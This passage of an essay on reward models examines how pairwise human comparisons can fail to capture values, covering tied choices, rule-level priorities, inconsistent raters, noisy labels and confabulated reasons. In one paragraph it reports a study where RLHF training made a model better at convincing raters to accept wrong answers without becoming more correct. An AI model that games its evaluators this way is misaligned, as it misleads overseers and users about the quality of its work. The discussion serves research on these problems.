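Agrawal and colleagues used the same formula for the Moral Machine, but their score was a sum of 22 weights. A reward model for a chatbot is a neural network that takes the whole answer as input, so its score can depend on any combination of features, including ones nobody has thought to list.

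The penalty for each comparison is −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the network gave to the answer the person chose. If the network scored the chosen answer two points higher than the other, *P* is 0.88 and the penalty is 0.13. If it scored the chosen answer two points lower, the penalty is 2.13. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty, which pushes the scores of chosen answers up and those of rejected answers down.

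The formula's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 points to every answer would not change any prediction, so comparisons alone cannot teach the model whether the better of two answers is good or merely less bad. The formula also assumes that all answers lie on one scale. If 75% of people prefer A to B, then A must score 1.1 points more than B. If 75% also prefer B to C, then A must score 2.2 points more than C, so the formula predicts that 90% will prefer A to C, whatever the three answers are about.

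A reward model therefore resembles Yudkowsky's picture of the brain, in which a complex computation ends in one quantity. The model can still represent complicated values, but the score it gives an answer doesn't include the reasons for it.

### Two ties with different causes

When two options have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will choose each of them half the time. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) describes two states of mind that could lie behind such a tie. A person is in conflict when strong reasons oppose each other, and indifferent when there are hardly any reasons at all. She would be in conflict if she had to decide whether a trolley hits her mother or 1,000 strangers, and indifferent if it will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. If she chooses at random in both situations, a reward model gets the same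 data from each.

Flanigan and Si distinguish the two states by adding up the evidence for each option separately. Suppose this person has two priorities, saving as many lives as possible and protecting her family, and gives each a weight of 0.5.

| What the trolley can spare | Evidence for the first | Evidence for the second | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her mother or 1,000 strangers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
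| An old sandwich or a plastic bag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 strangers or one stranger | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In Flanigan and Si's model, a person is indifferent if the total is below some threshold. She is conflicted if the total is large but the difference, as a proportion of the total, is below a second threshold. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the last column. Flanigan and Si prove that it is a special case of their model in which both thresholds are zero, so nobody is ever indifferent or conflicted and any hesitation is treated as noise.

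Improving one option slightly shows the difference between the two ties. If somebody tapes a banknote to the sandwich, she will save the sandwich, but if one more stranger joins the 1,000, she will be as torn as before. On a single scale, any improvement to one of two equal options should break the tie. A machine acting for her could safely pick either the sandwich or the bag but ought to ask before choosing between her mother and the strangers, and a score difference of zero does not distinguish these cases.

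Some researchers let people decline to choose. Raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, could say that two answers were "about the same". That label suits a rater who is indifferent, but it poorly describes a choice between one's mother and 1,000 people.

People often seem conflicted when they make moral comparisons. Flanigan and Si reexamined the transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth, hedging or saying the choice was hard. They found at least one sign in 18 of the 20 interviews. One interviewee said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." These signs do not prove that anyone was unable to decide, since people also hedge to be polite or to seem thoughtful.

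When undecided people have to answer anyway, the result depends on how they break the tie. Flanigan and Si simulated people with five priorities who broke ties by flipping a coin, following their most important priority, or favouring whichever candidate was more like themselves. A learner that took all the answers at face value still made good decisions on average, losing between 0.5% and 2.6% of the value at stake. In the worst single case, though, it lost 21% with the coin, 17% with the top priority and 39% with the bias towards similar people.

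Letting the simulated people report indecision also made learning faster. An answer of "I can't decide" narrows down the weights much more than a choice of A over B, because it shows that the two sides are nearly balanced rather than only which side has more weight. With a moderate amount of indecision, a learner that used these reports needed about 25 questions to bring its total error below 0.05, on a scale where 2 is the worst possible. After 100 questions its error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for a learner that used forced choices and 0.34 for one that discarded the undecided answers. Asking people whether they were indifferent or in conflict made learning almost no faster, so a single "can't decide" button would be enough for learning the weights, though the distinction would still matter for a machine that has to determine when to ask.

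These gains come only from simulations, and real people might press the button to avoid thinking. Flanigan and Si's learner used active learning, which means it picked each question to be as informative as possible. In simulations from 2024, Keswani and colleagues found that active learning can do no better than random questions, or even worse, when a person's moral preferences change drastically and there are many features to consider.

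### Priorities about a whole rule

Some things people want from a decision-maker concern all its decisions together. Someone may want a hospital to divide kidneys fairly between regions, or a chatbot to recommend a variety of newspapers over a year. Such a wish is hard to express by choosing between two patients or two replies, because the right choice depends on the hospital's or chatbot's other decisions.

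Flanigan and Si use a small example to show how such a priority can disappear. A rule decides whether Ann or Bob gets each of two equally valuable goods. A person who cares about equality wants them to get one each. A researcher asks her who should get the first good. She would say Ann if Bob will get the second, and Bob if Ann will. She doesn't know who will get the second, so her concern for equality gives her no reason to prefer either answer. The same happens with the second good.

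Suppose that 99% of what she cares about is equality and 1% is favouring her relatives, and that Ann is her sister. Her answers to both questions will lean slightly towards Ann. A learner that handles each case separately will treat family as her only priority and give both goods to Ann. If a rule that satisfied both priorities perfectly would score 1, sharing the goods scores 0.995. Giving both to Ann scores 0.01, and giving both to Bob, the worst possible rule, scores 0.

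Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out like this in every comparison, no number of comparisons can reveal how much weight a person gives it. A priority that cancels only partly can mislead the learner. If the person thinks Ann should have 60% of the two goods and Bob 40%, an equal split is the closest option. But the person would rather give both to Ann than both to Bob, and so leans towards Ann each time. The learner again gives Ann everything.

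The proof assumes that the person has no information about the other decisions and gives every possibility equal weight. A researcher could avoid the problem by telling her that Bob has already received the second good, or by asking her to compare two complete rules. This is easy with two goods, but nobody could read everything a chatbot would tell millions of people under each rule. Raters would need summaries, and somebody would have to decide what to include in them.

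### Answers that change

Training on choices also assumes that a person would choose the same way again. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested this over several sessions spanning up to two weeks. In each session, participants made 60 choices, each between two imaginary kidney patients who differed in eight features. Six of the dilemmas appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered each time so that people would not recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

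On average, people changed their answers to the repeated dilemmas between 6% and 20% of the time. They changed them least often when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and more often when the features were evenly divided. The evenly divided dilemmas would teach a machine the most about how someone weighs one consideration against another.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. They measured each model's complexity by its entropy, which is 0 if a single feature decides everything and about 2.1 if all eight count equally. Among people whose answers were fairly steady, entropy tended to fall from session to session because they increasingly relied on the feature that mattered most to them. Others used many features throughout, and some of them kept changing how much weight they gave each one. Models made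 far more mistakes when trained on the choices of people whose answers and weights were both unsteady. For one type of network, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher than for the steadiest group.

If people's decisions became simpler because they were getting tired, a machine should follow their earlier choices, but if they had worked out what they cared about, it should follow the later ones. Keswani and colleagues point out that the choices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. If the second is correct for many people, some of the complexity in moral judgments is temporary and goes away as people make up their minds.

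The 132 people who completed all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them, ranked the features, and could describe their strategy in their own words. Keswani and colleagues compared these reports with the weights inferred from the choices. In the ratings, the mismatch was largest for the people with the steadiest answers, probably because they said that several features mattered when their choices depended on very few. (The evidence for this difference is borderline, with a *p*-value of 0.05, and the groups did not differ significantly in the accuracy of their rankings or descriptions.)

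The clinicians and stockbrokers of the 1960s had overstated the complexity of their judgments in the same way. But such a report isn't necessarily mistaken, because someone who uses drinking habits only to break ties can truthfully say that they matter, even though they rarely decide a choice. Keswani and colleagues also compared groups of participants and did not calculate how accurate people were overall, so the comparison doesn't show whether people know their moral weights as well as Morris's participants knew their weights for homes.

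Ratings of chatbots can be inconsistent too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two public collections of ratings for pairs that the same person had given to the same or very similar material. Scores on a 100-point scale differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these pairs in one collection and 36% in the other. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a friendly greeting on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 and then 54.

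These two cases resemble Flanigan and Si's two ties. Raters have little reason to give a routine greeting one score over another, so their ratings are close to random. A neutral answer about a controversial person could seem admirably balanced or annoyingly evasive, and the score depends on which comes to mind. Averaging many ratings works well enough for the greeting, but for the neutral answer it would combine two opinions the same rater holds without recording either.

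One way to deal with inconsistent raters is to leave them out. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this with ratings of how harmful various requests were, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher. They interpret this as a sign that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. But people who score nearly everything close to 100 have little room to contradict themselves, so some of them may look consistent only because they are strict. If so, leaving out the inconsistent raters would change whose values the machine learns, as well as how reliable the data are.

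Developers may not notice when unreliable choices damage a reward model. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on a public collection of about 160,000 comparisons after reversing some of the choices at random. With 10% reversed, the smaller of two models picked the better answer only 0.9 percentage points less often. But the average gap between the scores of better and worse answers shrank much faster, and halved when between a sixth and a third of the choices were reversed, depending on the model. Wu also had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 replies to a question. When a model was trained with half the choices reversed, which is pure noise, the replies it picked scored higher as the number of replies grew, but were no better than replies picked at random.

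The damage also depended on which choices were wrong. Reversing the 30% of comparisons with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed what the model had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less harm. Real raters are most likely to waver on close comparisons, though they would not get every one backwards, as happened in Wu's setup.

### Quick and considered ratings

Raters often work fast, so a reward model may mostly learn people's first reactions. It is unclear whether these differ much from considered judgments. Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig reported in 2011 that people under time pressure were less willing to sacrifice one person to save several in certain dilemmas. Gustav Tinghög and colleagues later tested more than 1,400 people in three countries and found no effect of time pressure on moral judgments.

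In the study by Keswani and colleagues, people who took longer over the repeated dilemmas changed their answers slightly more often, even when the analysis accounted for how hard they found the dilemmas. They may have thought longer because they were unsure, or they may have noticed considerations they had missed the last time, so the result doesn't show that thinking made them inconsistent.

The strength of a preference could be a better sign of stability than the time spent on it. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people compared the same chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first rated "much better" and 58.6% of those they had rated "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the gap could easily be chance. The researchers then tested their models only on the "much better" comparisons,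 because the others were less consistent. That is a sensible way to get clean data, but it removes the close calls, and a model can do well on the rest without having learned how people make hard trade-offs.

Quick ratings cause a more obvious problem when an answer takes time to check. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers from a language model before and after training on human feedback. After the training, the model was no better at the tasks, but people were more likely to accept its wrong answers, by 24 percentage points for questions about long passages and by 18 for programming problems. The model had learned to produce answers that convinced raters who wanted correct ones. The researchers could detect this failure because they knew the right answers, but they would have no answer key for whether a piece of advice was wise.

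### Asking raters for their reasons

A rater's written reason can separate explanations that fit the same choices. Suppose a rater always picks the longer of two answers, and the longer answer is always more accurate. A reward model can't determine from her choices which feature she cares about, but she can write "this one gets the dates right". The confusion is realistic, since even Wu's reward models trained on uncorrupted data gave somewhat higher scores to longer answers.

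Developers have started to collect such reasons. *RightDiff* (2026) uses the HelpSteer3 dataset partly to check how a reward model reaches its verdicts. In that dataset, professional raters wrote a reason with each comparison. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses human-written critiques to train reward models. If the written reasons are confabulated, training on them could teach a model to explain itself the way people do without teaching it what actually led people to their judgments.

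Wu tested how far raters' reasons can be trusted by adapting the choice-blindness experiments to chatbot answers. Fifty people each made 20 comparisons and then explained some of their choices. Four times per person, the page asking for an explanation showed the rejected answer as the one they had selected. People did not object in 91% of these cases. One person had chosen an answer that explained how the planet Venus came to share the name "morning star" with Lucifer. When shown the rejected answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, this person praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

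This rate is higher than for moral opinions, where people missed about half of the reversals, but the task may have made the switch easy to miss. The answers were new to the raters, and their choices agreed with the collection's existing labels only 56% of the time, so many pairs were probably close to ties. Some people also gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen, which suggests that they remembered that answer without noticing the switch. Because Wu switched the answers after people had chosen, the experiment casts doubt on their explanations rather than their choices.

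Even a confabulated reason may contain useful information. The person who praised the answer about Lucifer did not choose it for its accuracy, but probably does want answers to be accurate. One can test whether reasons are informative by seeing if they help predict choices that people have not explained.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) ran such a test in *From Weights to Words*. A language model first wrote reasons for and against many options, then condensed them into ten dimensions. For everyday moral dilemmas, these included moral integrity, social harmony and privacy. Next, 450 people each made 20 choices about which of two actions was more ethical or understandable. After every choice, some of them saw three statements the system had inferred about their values. One group could keep or delete each statement, and another could change its strength on a five-step scale. A parallel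 experiment with 449 people used choices between films.

The table compares models that used people's edits with models that used only their choices. The first two rows give the percentage-point change in accuracy on choices not used for fitting. The last two rows show which summary of their own preferences people liked better, and positive numbers mean they preferred the edited version.

| | Keep or delete | Change the strength |
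|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, moral dilemmas | +4.5 | +2.3 |
| Accuracy, films | −0.7 | +2.6 |
| Liking, moral dilemmas | +0.47 | +0.64 |
| Liking, films | +1.07 | +1.37 |

Edits improved the predictions for moral dilemmas in both groups, which would be surprising if people were making things up. For films, deleting statements did not improve accuracy, yet people liked the resulting summaries even more than those for dilemmas. A person's agreement with a description of her values is therefore a poor test of its accuracy, as McHugh and colleagues had argued about reasons.

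The gain for dilemmas could also come from people trying to be consistent. Someone who has just confirmed that she values privacy may choose the more private option next time, and the edits would then predict her choices partly because the edits had changed those choices. Earlier choice-blindness experiments give this explanation some support, since people who accepted a switched choice between faces tended to stick with it later. Wojtowicz and colleagues also chose some of their models' settings after the experiment, using cross-validation to get the best predictions.

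Edits helped most when the system had data on only a few choices, and their advantage shrank as it got more. For ordinary trade-offs, then, reasons may mainly save time, because further comparisons would eventually supply the same information. Comparisons cannot replace reasons so easily when they don't reveal what someone wants, as with equality between Ann and Bob. Flanigan and Si therefore suggest asking people to state their priorities directly, then using comparisons to work out how much each one matters. This division makes sense because people seem to find it easier to name a concern, such as fairness between regions, than to put a number on it. But it would miss principles that people follow but cannot state, as was the case for most people with intended harm.

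A rubric, which is a list of criteria for scoring answers, sets out the reasons for a score in advance and can prevent some misunderstandings. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. A rater who always takes it to mean informative will pass every test of consistency, even when the developers meant something else. Spelling out the criteria would fix this, but then somebody has to write down what makes an answer good, which is the task that feedback was supposed to avoid.

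People who write a rubric may also not know their criteria until they have seen some answers. In 2024, Shreya Shankar and colleagues watched nine professionals build automatic checks for language model output. The professionals needed criteria to grade the output, but grading it led them to add new criteria and reinterpret old ones. A team that writes its rubric first should therefore expect to revise it after reading real answers, and to regrade the early ones.
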